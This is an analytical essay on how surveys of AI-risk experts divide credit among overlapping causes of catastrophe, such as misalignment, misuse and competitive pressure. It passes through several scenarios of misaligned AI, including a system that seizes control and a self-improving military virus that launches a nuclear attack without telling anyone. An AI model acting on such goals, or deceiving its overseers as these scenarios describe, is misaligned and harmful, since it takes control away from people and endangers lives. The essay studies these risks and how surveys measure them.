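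The Shapley value treats two causes alike when both were equally necessary. That makes it a fair way to divide credit, but it doesn't measure how much each cause did. Levine cites a 1978 paper by Kempthorne, who argued that such divisions are meaningless for understanding how several forces jointly produce an outcome. For example, the Shapley value for misuse is 17.5, but misuse causes 10 catastrophes alone and is needed for 25.

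### Why the structural share depends most on the rule

Switching from the proximate-cause rule to the earliest-cause rule changes the shares of misalignment and structural causes by 45 points each. Misalignment's share never falls below 20%, because 20 of the catastrophes need no other listed cause. Structural causes never act alone in this example, so their whole share depends on the rule.

The pattern is likely to hold for many real respondents, since competition rarely causes the harm directly. It leads people to release a system too early, neglect security or hand over a decision, and the harm comes when the system misbehaves or somebody abuses it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write that competitive pressure often works through other mechanisms instead of starting a catastrophe itself, and they mention its effects on testing, access, safety margins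 and the timing of releases. A survey with options for misalignment and misuse already covers the last step in most of these scenarios.

People also tend to overestimate the importance of the last step. Rothman and Greenland give the example of a light switch, which seems to be the only cause of the light going on because it is the part that people touch. The wiring and the power supply are just as necessary, but nobody thinks about them once they are in place, until the bulb fails. Competition between AI companies is like the wiring. Rothman's 1976 definition of a cause, which appears in *Educational note*, includes whatever "initiates or permits" a sequence of events, so it covers structural causes, which mostly permit events rather than initiate them.

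Sometimes, though, a structural cause is the only cause on a survey's list that is involved, as when untested business software fails across the economy without any misalignment, misuse or war. If 10 of the respondent's catastrophes were like this, structural causes would get at least 10 under every rule. A structural cause in the middle of a longer chain gets less credit. Suppose a war starts a race to automate weapons, and one of the automated systems then seizes control. Counting the earliest cause credits the war, and counting the proximate cause credits misalignment, so the race gets nothing under either rule.

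The structural figure also depends on what respondents call structural. A respondent who agreed with *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that incentives play some part in nearly every case might say that all 100 of her catastrophes needed competitive pressure, including the 55 she hadn't connected with it before. If every necessary cause were counted in full, the structural figure would rise from 45 to 100 and the total from 160 to 215. If each catastrophe were split equally among its causes, the structural figure would rise from 22.5 to 47.5. Under the proximate-cause rule, it would stay at zero.

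Levine shows that counting being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer would give an attributable fraction of 100% without explaining what causes the disease. A high structural figure is more informative if the respondent has a particular pressure in mind, such as a race between two companies to release a product, and can describe a catastrophe that would have happened without it.

### Whether one cause is the main one

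When a catastrophe has several necessary causes, there may be no main one for respondents to recognise, as Rothman and Greenland's example of two poultry farmers suggests. Chickens in the example develop yellow legs only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. One farmer keeps several breeds, feeds them all yellow corn, and sees yellow legs in only one breed, so he concludes that the cause is genetic. The other keeps only that breed, feeds some of the birds white corn, and sees yellow legs only in the rest, so he concludes that the cause is diet. Each is right about what makes the difference on his own farm. But every yellow-legged bird on either farm needed both causes, and Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to say how much of the effect is due to each.

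Experts on AI may be in the same position as the farmers. An engineer who takes competition for granted and compares training methods will see misalignment as the main cause of the 30 catastrophes that required both. A diplomat who takes flawed systems for granted and compares a world with a treaty to one without will see competition as the main cause, even if the two agree completely about what would happen in each case.

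Sometimes, though, there is a main cause, for example when the other cause was rarely necessary. Suppose the respondent decides that in 24 of those 30 catastrophes the company would have released the dangerous system even without any competitors. Those 24 then count as misalignment alone. The earliest-cause rule now gives misalignment 44 instead of 20 and structural causes 21 instead of 45, while the proximate-cause figures stay the same. The two rules differ by 21 points for misalignment, down from 45. So the reply is right about respondents who think one factor would usually have been enough, given the normal state of the world. A survey can identify them by asking whether the catastrophe would have happened without the other factor.

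The amount of harm from each cause can also show which is the main one. Suppose terrorists release a pathogen that kills 900,000 people, and in the same year a misaligned hospital system independently kills 150,000. Together they pass the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths, which neither would have passed alone. Misuse is still clearly the main cause, because it accounts for 86% of the deaths. In the respondent's mixed cases, the deaths can't be divided this way, because a single disaster kills everyone and requires both causes.

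Misalignment is necessary in 65 of the 100 catastrophes, more than any other cause, which is one sensible meaning of "the main cause of AI risk". This doesn't help assign a particular catastrophe to one cause, and Levine writes that choosing between two necessary causes of a single catastrophe is often arbitrary.

### How death statistics choose one cause

An arbitrary choice can still be useful if everyone makes the same one, as in official death statistics. A doctor writes on the death certificate the chain of conditions that led to the death, from the immediate cause back to the condition that started it, and lists other contributing conditions separately. Under the World Health Organization's rules, the statistics use a single underlying cause, the disease or injury that began the chain. For injuries, the underlying cause is the circumstances of the accident or violence, so someone who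 dies of a skull fracture after a car crash counts as a traffic death.

This resembles the earliest-cause rule but is partly a convention. When a person with HIV dies of tuberculosis, the death counts as an HIV death, even if the tuberculosis infection dates from childhood and the HIV infection came decades later. The chain also stops at diseases and injuries. A smoker's death from lung cancer counts as a lung cancer death, and the pressure to work in a dusty factory doesn't appear in the figures. To find out how many deaths smoking causes, researchers have to estimate an attributable fraction separately. Background causes such as smoking therefore get no share in the statistics, much as competitive pressure gets none under the proximate-cause rule.

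The convention counts each death once, so the total is right and statisticians can compare countries and decades. Some statistical offices, including the US office, also publish counts of every condition listed on death certificates, which show how often diabetes, for example, contributes to deaths from something else. These counts add up to more than the number of deaths, just as the respondent's attributable fractions add up to 160%.

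Surveys of AI experts could also adopt a convention, but they would lack some of the conditions that make one work for deaths. A coder applies existing rules to a chain of causes that a doctor has written down. A respondent has to imagine the catastrophe herself, including the order of events, and may not think about the rule until she has to choose an option. With a written rule and a few worked examples, a survey could get everyone to sort mixed cases the same way. The published results would still need to include the convention, because readers could not work it out from the shares alone.

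### When no cause comes last

Both the proximate-cause and the earliest-cause rules assume that the causes come in a clear order. That may not be true of the "accumulative" catastrophes Kasirzadeh (2024) describes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a modest trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts these with "decisive" catastrophes, which are sudden, large events such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

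Her main example is set in 2040, when AI has filled public debate with convincing fakes, spread surveillance and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then cyberattacks cause continent-wide blackouts. Financial markets collapse, riots break out, and failures of AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

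A respondent who had to choose one proximate cause could make a case for several. War comes last and would presumably kill many people, but the collapse may already have been irreversible before the war spread. The cyberattacks set off the crisis, which suggests misuse, although a healthier society might have recovered from them. The earliest cause is also hard to identify, because the fakes, the surveillance and the job losses built up together over years. Someone who saw the whole process as the cause would call the catastrophe structural.

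Kasirzadeh argues that there is no inherent reason to think accumulative catastrophes are less likely than decisive ones. A thought experiment can't show how likely they are, and she calls for computer simulations to develop the idea further. But a respondent who expects many catastrophes of this kind will find it hard to name a last cause, even if the survey defines the term clearly.

Counting every necessary cause may not help either, because a gradual collapse may not depend on any single disruption. Suppose that five disruptions weaken society and that any four of them would have been enough to cause the collapse. If all five happen, preventing one would not have stopped the collapse, so none of them is a necessary cause. The attributable fraction of each is therefore zero, although together they caused the whole disaster. This is a form of overdetermination. *Redundant causation from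 a sufficient cause perspective* also uses that term for someone who completes two sufficient sets of causes at the same moment. The Shapley value still works here, and it gives each disruption a fifth of the catastrophe because the five are interchangeable.

If 10 of the respondent's 100 catastrophes were overdetermined, they would add nothing to the total under the rule that counts every necessary cause, because none of their causes was necessary. Attributable fractions can therefore also add up to less than 100%. A total of exactly 100% doesn't prove that every catastrophe had a single cause, since those with several necessary causes may have raised the total by as much as overdetermined ones lowered it.

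## What respondents are told to do with several causes

The respondent with 100 imagined catastrophes could choose from five assignment rules. Some survey designers choose the rule themselves, and others leave the choice to respondents. This difference strongly affects the results.

### Choosing one main cause

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about human extinction or disempowerment. Each model gave a probability and then chose which of four causes "would most likely be its primary cause" if the outcome occurred. Kauk asked every model five times and shuffled the causes each time, so that no cause benefited from always being listed first. His definitions of the causes are shortened from a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.

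| Cause | Definition in brief | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | Systems far more intelligent than people are inherently hard to control | 88% |
| AI race | Competition compels companies or states to deploy unsafe AI or hand control to it | 10% |
| Organisational risks | Human error and complex systems lead to catastrophic accidents | 1% |
| Malicious use | People intentionally use powerful AI to cause widespread harm | 0% |

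These respondents are AI models, and Kauk warns that their outputs are not beliefs. The answers probably echo the text the models learned from, including published polls of experts, and the way developers trained them to respond. The models mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or the like in 18% of their explanations. Much of the writing on extinction from AI is about systems that escape control, so the 88% may largely reflect how common that story is and should not be reported as a finding about expert opinion.

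The instruction would cause trouble with human respondents too, because it makes them simplify twice. They must decide which cause of a mixed catastrophe is primary, and then which primary cause is most likely across all the catastrophes they can imagine. The respondent with 100 catastrophes would name rogue AI if she went by the proximate cause, since misalignment comes last in 65 of them. She would name the AI race if she went by the earliest cause, since competition comes first in 45. Either way, her single answer leaves out the other causes in her 60 mixed cases.

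Kauk told the models that the causes "can interact" and that they should choose "the most important driver". This acknowledges mixed cases but gives no way to decide them. The wording may also be inconsistent, because "driver" suggests a background pressure, while "primary cause" could as easily mean whatever does the damage.

The definitions also overlap. Organisational risks include malicious actors stealing models, and malicious use includes deliberately releasing uncontrolled AI agents. The catastrophe with the stolen model, which began with a race between companies, fits all four options. Two language models that name different causes may therefore be describing the same event, so the 10% for the AI race may not reflect any disagreement with the 88%.

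The 88% is a share of answers and doesn't show how much of the risk any model put on rogue AI. Multiplying it by 10%, the median probability that the models gave for the outcome, therefore doesn't give an 8.8% chance of a catastrophe from rogue AI. For the same reason, the 88% can't be compared with the half of the risk that the typical respondent in the 2020 survey gave to the three misalignment scenarios. Under Kauk's instruction, someone with that view would name misalignment every time, unless a single other cause accounted for the entire other half.

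Kauk ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, from no working before the answer to the maximum. In 28% of these combinations of model and setting, the five runs did not all name the same cause. This gives a slight hint of how close some choices were, though some of the disagreement is chance, since a language model's answers vary from run to run. The published explanations might reveal which contributing causes the models mentioned alongside the one they chose, but Kauk's analysis of their content covers only the references to surveys and experts.

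### Asking about necessary causes separately

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) instead asked about two causes in separate questions and let the answers overlap. He sent the survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university institutes, or who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied, about 38%.

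Both questions were about the chance that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been". The first was about a loss resulting from "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the second about a loss resulting from "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

Neither question required the cause to be the main one. In a note on the research question, Bensinger asked respondents to compare our future with that of a world as similar as possible, except that humanity makes a huge effort on technical safety. He suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone builds an AI as capable as people. If the loss would not happen in that world, too little research counted as a necessary cause of it.

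He had originally planned to ask only about research, and added the question about AI systems after another researcher, Carl Shulman, suggested something like it. He kept both because the answers might differ a lot. Someone who thinks AI systems would still go wrong after all that research should give a lower probability on the research question than on the one about AI systems.

The median answers were 20% for too little research and 30% for AI systems not doing what people intended. The means were about 30% and 40%.

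Adding the answers to these two questions makes no sense, because the same catastrophe can count in full under both. This happens when an AI system pursues goals nobody intended and more research would have prevented it. One respondent answered 98% and 96%, which add up to 194%. These answers imply at least a 94% chance of a catastrophe that involves both causes. Less extreme answers leave the size of the overlap unclear. Someone who gives the median answers, 20% for too little research and 30% for misaligned AI, could think that every loss from too little research is also a loss from misaligned AI, so the chance of a loss from either is 30%. Or they could see no overlap, which would make it 50%.

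Subtracting the answers is no safer. The difference gives the chance that AI systems go wrong however much research people do, but only if every loss from too little research also involves AI systems going wrong. One respondent answered 10% for research and 5% for AI systems, explaining that a truly massive research effort might also repair failures of coordination, such as those that could lead to nuclear war. At least half of the risk this person attributed to too little research therefore did not involve AI systems going wrong.

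The answers aren't conditional shares either, because Bensinger didn't ask for the total risk from AI. Using a total from elsewhere doesn't work. The 2020 survey's median total was 10%, so dividing Bensinger's 30% by it would attribute 300% of all AI risk to misaligned AI. His respondents were evidently more worried. Five of the 27 who named their employer worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the 2020 survey, and the median answer at MIRI to the question about AI systems was 70%.

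### One question per cause, and one for the total

Between June and October 2022, the 169 forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave separate probabilities for catastrophes from AI, nuclear weapons and natural events other than disease, and another for a catastrophe from any source. The organisers left pathogens out of the main tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information, but asked about them in a later survey, which most of the forecasters answered.

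Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the organisers, gives the superforecasters' median forecasts. The table shows them for the period to 2100, with the sum of the separate forecasts added.

| Cause | More than 10% of humans die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people remain |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
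| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural events | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the above | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Any cause, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

In both columns the sum is smaller than the total, but forecasters may still have counted some catastrophes twice. Counting a catastrophe under two causes raises the sum relative to the total, and catastrophes that fall under none of the listed causes lower it. If the first column's figures came from a single forecaster, the unlisted catastrophes would exceed the double-counted ones by 1.07 percentage points. That could mean no double counting and 1.07 points of unlisted catastrophes, or 2 points of double counting and 3.07 points of unlisted ones.

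A smaller complication is that two separate disasters could happen in the same century, and they would count twice in the sum but once in the total. If the causes were independent, this would account for only about 0.2 points. The figures are also medians, which need not add up, and the pathogen figures come from a somewhat different group of people.

AI's share of extinction risk depends heavily on whether it is calculated from the sum of the listed risks or from the forecasters' total. Dividing 0.38% by the total of 1% gives 38%, while dividing it by the sum gives 81%. The 81% figure assumes that nothing outside the list could reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, and the forecasters' total suggests that they didn't believe this. For the lesser catastrophe, the two shares are 24% and 27%, so a reader could easily use the wrong method without noticing.

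The separate total also shows that different rules for mixed cases cannot fully explain the gap between the tournament's AI specialists and its superforecasters. The specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 12% and of extinction from AI at 3%, both far above the superforecasters' figures for AI. The superforecasters put the total risk from all causes at 9.05% and 1%, so they would still have been below the specialists even if they had counted every catastrophe under AI. The typical members of the two groups must therefore have disagreed about the danger itself, which fits with the finding by Karger and colleagues that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion.

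The rule for mixed cases matters more when comparing AI with nuclear weapons or pathogens. As Hadshar summarises it, the AI question was about the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". It is unclear from the word "cause" alone whether a nuclear war started by a faulty AI system belongs under AI, nuclear weapons or both. The teams' written rationales for their forecasts show that several teams considered such cases when answering the AI question. One team thought that AI was making nuclear war more likely because armed forces adopt new technology without understanding it. Another reported that many members had mentioned an AI releasing an engineered pathogen, by accident or on purpose.

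The extinction forecasts give a rough indication of whether the forecasters also counted these cases under other causes. If they had counted every extinction through an AI-designed pathogen or an AI-triggered nuclear war under both AI and the other cause, those two routes could make up at most 0.084 of the 0.38 points for AI (0.01 for engineered pathogens plus 0.074 for nuclear weapons), or about 22%. Yet the teams listed nuclear weapons and pathogens among the main ways AI might kill everyone, so some forecasters may have counted such cases only under AI. The inference is weak, because the teams also described other routes, such as tiny self-replicating machines and AI systems using up the resources people need, and these may account for most of the 0.38.

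The tournament's results so far don't show how forecasters would have classified a catastrophe with two causes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes, and these are short-term questions on subjects such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks.

### How respondents read the question

When a survey gives no rule for mixed cases, each respondent has to adopt one. Few surveys collect any evidence of which. The best comes from the comments that Bensinger's respondents left, and it suggests that even careful instructions leave a lot open. Four of them named a second reading of a question and said how it would change their answer:

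| Question | Answer given | Other reading | Answer on that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems not doing what people intended | 96% | Leaves out cases in which the people deploying the AI didn't care what it would do | About 85% |
| The same | 56% | Takes the wording literally, so that it includes AI that defies bad intentions and does some good | About 38% |
| The same | 50% | Leaves out futures that fall short because nobody builds sufficiently advanced AI | About 15% |
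| Too little technical safety research | 15% | Counts careful work while building the AI as research, as well as work done beforehand | About 30% |

Answers shift by 11 to 35 percentage points from one reading to the next, even though the respondents' beliefs stay the same. Only the 96% answer clearly involves a catastrophe with two causes, carelessness and a misaligned system. The others depend on what counts as a given cause, which respondents have to decide before they can sort mixed cases.

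The comments also show that respondents treated competition in different ways. One respondent gave 26% to too little research and 66% to AI systems going wrong. They explained the gap partly by the possibility that making AI safe always makes it less capable, so that competition leads to disaster. This respondent counted a catastrophe caused by both competition and misalignment under the question about AI systems, much as the proximate-cause rule would.

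Another respondent, who answered 25% and 30%, reasoned that a civilisation prepared to pause for such an enormous research project must also be willing to give up some competitive advantage. In this imagined world, both the shortage of research and the pressure to hurry were gone, and so was most of the risk. Bensinger told people in a note to keep everything else as similar as possible, so this reading arguably departs from the instructions. But the respondent had a point, because it is hard to imagine 200 years of unhurried research in a world where companies are still racing one another, and the note includes no guidance on how to hold the race constant.

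A third respondent answered 20% for research and 90% for AI systems, reasoning that technical research was necessary but that avoiding disaster would take much more. Another had answered 25% and 30%. The gap between their answers on AI systems clearly reflects different beliefs. Their answers on research are close, but they had imagined different worlds. The respondent who answered 25% had removed the race along with the shortage of research, while the one who answered 20% seems to have left most other problems in place. So a but-for question can produce false agreement as well as false disagreement.

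The tournament's rationales show how a team might count several causes under one heading. In one team's story, a military programme with lax safety protocols develops a computer virus that can improve itself. The developers test whether it can take over control systems and launch a nuclear attack on a hostile country, and it passes. The virus then decides to prove itself in a real situation and launches the attack without telling anyone. The team offered this as a way for AI to cause a catastrophe, but it is also a nuclear war. On Kauk's list it would fit rogue AI, organisational risks and the AI race, and perhaps malicious use, since the military built the virus as a weapon.

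In its rationale, another team divided the risk from AI systems less general than people into the risk from AI used where there is already a danger of catastrophe, such as war or pathogens, and the risk from AI used throughout critical systems such as energy, food supply and finance. The team therefore counted structural scenarios as AI catastrophes. The rationale does not show whether each member gave these scenarios the same weight, or any weight, in the final forecast.

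All this evidence is biased. Bensinger noticed that people who gave high probabilities were more likely to leave substantive comments, so the four readings in the table may not be typical. The tournament's rationales were team summaries, written partly to persuade, with prizes for good ones. They contain the arguments a team thought worth making, and would not show that a forecaster had quietly counted every AI-triggered war under nuclear weapons. The only evidence from the 2020 survey is one respondent's recollection of not knowing whether to include catastrophes that a good AI would have prevented.

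No study seems to have directly tested how experts on AI risk assign catastrophes with several causes, either by asking them to classify the same cases or by giving random halves of a sample different assignment rules. How much respondents' rules affect published figures is therefore unknown. Some of the effects may cancel out in a group average if the rules differ at random. But if most respondents favour the last step in a chain of events, as people do with the light switch, the averages will understate structural causes, and surveying more people won't correct this.

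## Rating 24 overlapping risks one at a time

A survey can avoid much of this sorting by asking about each danger separately, so that a catastrophe with several causes can count under all of them. Experts can then give structural causes their own estimate without reducing the share for misalignment or misuse. Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study this way between September and November 2025 and published it in June 2026.

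The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries. More than two thirds of those who gave an employer worked at universities or other research organisations, and nine worked at leading AI companies. To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. In September the experts gave their first ratings and could add their reasons. In October and November they could revise their ratings after seeing everyone else's. Of the 272 experts, 214 took part in all three rounds.

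The 24 risks came from an existing taxonomy, built by sorting 1,725 published descriptions of AI risks. They range from toxic content and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varies from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

### A hundred points for every risk

MIT FutureTech, a research group, ran the study with the University of Queensland. According to the group, experts answering the main question had to assume "business as usual" and say "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur from" the named risk between 2025 and 2030. They divided 100 points among five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

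This is a constant-sum question, but experts divide the points among levels of severity, not kinds of catastrophe. An expert who puts 20 points on the catastrophic level for weapons has 80 left for milder harm from weapons, then gets another 100 points for misalignment. Her 24 catastrophic figures could add up to anything from 0% to 2,400%, so none of them is a share of the total risk.

The scale covered ten areas of harm, and its thresholds for a catastrophe included a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, a global collapse of democracy and a total loss of privacy. Saeri and colleagues doubt that the thresholds are equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They had raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion each year,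 but they left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion. One expert asked where to put losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

Some experts' comments show that they added up losses over the five years. One put the threshold for fraud at $20 billion a year, which comes to $100 billion by 2030, and thought AI scams had already passed it. Another calculated that a million software engineers each losing a year's salary of $100,000 would amount to a catastrophe, even in a future that was going well for most people. The figures for catastrophe therefore include ordinary harms that add up slowly as well as sudden disasters.

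### The ratings

Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks Saeri and colleagues list as most severe. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, weapons design or hacking that could let an AI system cause mass harm, whether or not anyone intends it. "Power centralization" means that AI concentrates wealth and power in a few hands.

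| Risk | Experts who rated it | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

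The intervals show how far the averages might move with a different sample of similar experts. They don't show how uncertain each expert was.

The top five are ranked by average severity over all five levels, not by chance of catastrophe. AI systems pursuing their own goals are missing from the list, although their chance of catastrophe was about 17%, well above that of false information. The list would therefore mislead someone who wants to know how misalignment compares with other risks.

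The second scenario, "pragmatic mitigations", assumes organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Five risks stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Misalignment fell to 9%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations for the larger falls. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or high figures may have more room to fall. The third explanation doesn't account for competitive dynamics, which started lower than dangerous capabilities and fell by the same ten points. One expert who rated competition thought companies could easily reduce the competitive pressure, for example by insuring one another and policing themselves. But the researchers deliberately left the mitigations vague, and experts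 seem to have imagined different ones. One said much of the reduction in misalignment risk would come from slowing AI progress, which few people would call a modest, cost-effective measure.

### One catastrophe under several headings

Saeri and colleagues give two accounts of whether the 24 risks overlap. In the supplementary materials, they write that the taxonomy was designed to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, and that experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks. In a note to the main text, they write that an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. They add that the taxonomy's makers put each risk under the most relevant heading and did not treat the headings as mutually exclusive.

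The note better describes what the experts faced. The taxonomy puts each written description of a risk in one category, even if the description covers more than one subject. But the experts were estimating the chance of events, and one event can fit several descriptions.

The definitions make this overlap unavoidable. The definition of dangerous capabilities includes mass harm that may come from malicious people, misaligned AI systems or system failure, so it covers some of the same catastrophes as weapons and misalignment. Competitive dynamics means a race between AI developers or states, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". The unsafe system then causes the harm, which would usually fall under another risk as well. If every rater took that definition literally, the 16.6% for competition might add almost nothing to the overall chance of a catastrophe.

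Many experts commented on these chains of causes. One said that competition contributes to many of the risks in five of the taxonomy's seven groups. Another suspected that people could lose control of their own affairs largely through interactions among millions of AI agents, which the taxonomy lists separately. One expert included the cost of scams when rating false information, while the comment that put the fraud threshold at $20 billion a year included much the same losses under fraud.

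Experts also disagreed about how to rate a risk that causes harm through other risks. One put 40% on a catastrophe from governance failure because such failure directly causes racing and unsafe deployment, which is close to counting every necessary cause. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because they thought it did no significant harm to society in itself and its effects belonged under the risks that follow from it. This is closer to the proximate-cause rule. A third called interactions between AI agents "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. Rating risks separately allows experts to count the same catastrophe under more than one risk but doesn't require it, so the averages mix different assignment rules.

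The rounds of feedback may have spread some of these rules among the experts. One expert revised their scores for competition after reading the other comments and deciding that it could lead to quite severe harm, through companies cutting corners on safety or rushing to deploy. The change might reflect a new belief about AI, or only a new view of which harms to count under competition.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

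Saeri and colleagues did not assess the probability that at least one of these risks becomes catastrophic, and they warn that 18 ratings of 10% or more should not be taken to mean that a catastrophe is likely. The ratings do set limits on that probability, though.

Suppose one person held all the average ratings as her own beliefs. Her highest rating is 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, so her chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 21.5%. It can't exceed the sum of the ratings or 100%, whichever is lower. Where it falls between these limits depends on how the risks are related.

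| Assumption | The five risks in the first table | The 18 risks at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Every catastrophe also counts under dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| The risks are independent | 63% | 85%, taking each as exactly 10% |
| No two risks become catastrophic together | 89.9% | Impossible, because the ratings add up to at least 180% |

If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one becomes catastrophic is 1 minus the product of the chances that each does *not*. With 18 risks at 10% each, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. With the actual ratings for the five risks in the first table and 10% for the other 13, it is 91%.

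Independence is a poor assumption for two reasons. Two headings may cover the same event, like the AI-assisted bioweapon, so adding them counts it twice. Different events may also tend to happen in the same future. If AI progresses very quickly and governments do little about it, fraud, job losses and cyberattacks could all pass the threshold. Both effects make the chance of at least one catastrophe lower than the figure calculated by assuming independence.

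How far below depends on the number of headings that become catastrophic when any of them does. All 24 ratings add up to at least 250%: 89.9% for the five in the table, 130% for the other 13 that reached 10%, and at least 30% for the remaining six. The chance of at least one catastrophe is this sum divided by the average number of headings involved:

chance of at least one catastrophe = sum of the ratings ÷ average number of catastrophic headings, in futures that have any

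For example, suppose companies race one another, regulators fail to slow them, thieves steal a poorly protected model, and they use its abilities to build a weapon. This catastrophe fits five headings: competitive dynamics, governance failure, AI security vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities, and weapons. If catastrophes fit five headings on average, the chance of at least one would be 50% or more. For that chance to be as low as the minimum of 21.5%, they would have to fit nearly 12 of the 24 on average. That is possible, since AI could go badly in many ways at once, but it requires far more overlap than in this example.

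This calculation assumes the small ratings are accurate, and they make up about 160 of the 250 percentage points. Experts can't easily tell a 5% chance from a 2% chance, and one who wants to allow for the unexpected may put a few points on the catastrophic level without much thought. One expert who rated toxic content gave catastrophe a small chance, but explained that it would also require something else, such as a widespread collapse of institutions. If the 19 smaller ratings were all double what they should be, the total would fall to about 170%. If each catastrophe were counted under five headings on average, the chance of one would then be 34% instead of 50%.

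The minimum is also somewhat uncertain, because a different group of experts rated each risk. The 21.5% is the average of the 120 experts who claimed knowledge of dangerous capabilities. If the other 152 saw no chance of any catastrophe, the average for the whole panel could be as low as 9.5%. Their ratings of other risks make that case unbelievable, but the whole panel never gave a figure from which to calculate a minimum.

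The total harm from AI could also be catastrophic without any single risk reaching the threshold. If fraud, cyberattacks and unreliable software each cost $40 billion over the five years, AI would have caused $120 billion in losses, but a rating of "catastrophic" would have been wrong for all three.

### How the ratings reached the public

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, repeats the researchers' warning that the probabilities should not be combined into one figure, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. Neil Thompson, the senior researcher, still found it "incredibly worrisome" that experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophe in so many areas. The number of areas is weak evidence, since 18 ratings of 10% could in principle all describe the same 10% chance. But his concern doesn't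 depend on that number, because a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from one of the risks within five years should already worry anyone who trusts the ratings.

Press coverage left out more of the detail. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts saw a one-in-five chance that AI would gain "dangerous weapons capabilities" or do harm on a scale that could kill millions. This seems to combine two risks, dangerous capabilities and weapons, each rated at about 21%. The chance of a catastrophe from at least one of them lies between 21.5%, if they overlap completely, and 42.5%, if they never occur together. The mention of millions of deaths also leaves out the other ways to reach the threshold, and the experts didn't say how much of their 21% was for deaths and how much for financial or political damage.

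On the project's own website, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Priority Risk View* loosely describes its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", but experts didn't have to choose one level. If all 120 raters of dangerous capabilities had put 21.5 points on the catastrophic level, the average would be 21.5%, even if none of them thought a catastrophe was the most likely outcome.

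### What separate ratings gain and lose

The main advantage of this format is that experts can attribute a catastrophe to more than one cause. The respondent with 100 imagined catastrophes could report all 45 that needed competitive pressure and all 65 that needed misalignment, without deciding which cause to assign the 30 that needed both. This is most useful for structural risks, which were not an option in the 2020 survey. Here, competition, governance failure, power centralization and inequality all have ratings that can be roughly compared with those for misalignment and weapons.

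Ratings, unlike shares, don't have to add up to a fixed total, so an expert can change one without adjusting the others. In the Delphi study, an expert could lower the rating for misalignment and leave the one for weapons unchanged. For the same reason, experts can skip subjects they don't know.

Because the experts rated each risk separately, the study can't show how important one kind of catastrophe is compared with the rest. Based on the average ratings, if a catastrophe happens, the chance that dangerous capabilities are among the risks involved could be anywhere from 21.5% to 100%. It is 21.5% if a catastrophe is certain, and 100% if the overall chance of a catastrophe is 21.5%. For competition, the range is from about 17% to 77%. Asking the experts for the chance that at least one of the 24 risks would become catastrophic would have narrowed both ranges a good deal.

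The ratings may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that their experts were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. They add that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. People who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Of the 826 experts the researchers invited directly or through other participants, 163 (20%) took part. The rest of the panel came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks.

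The researchers compared their figures with those on forecasting platforms and report that the two agree to within an order of magnitude. This is limited reassurance, since 2% and 20% are an order of magnitude apart. The tournament's forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were much lower, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they were for an event that kills about 800 times as many people.

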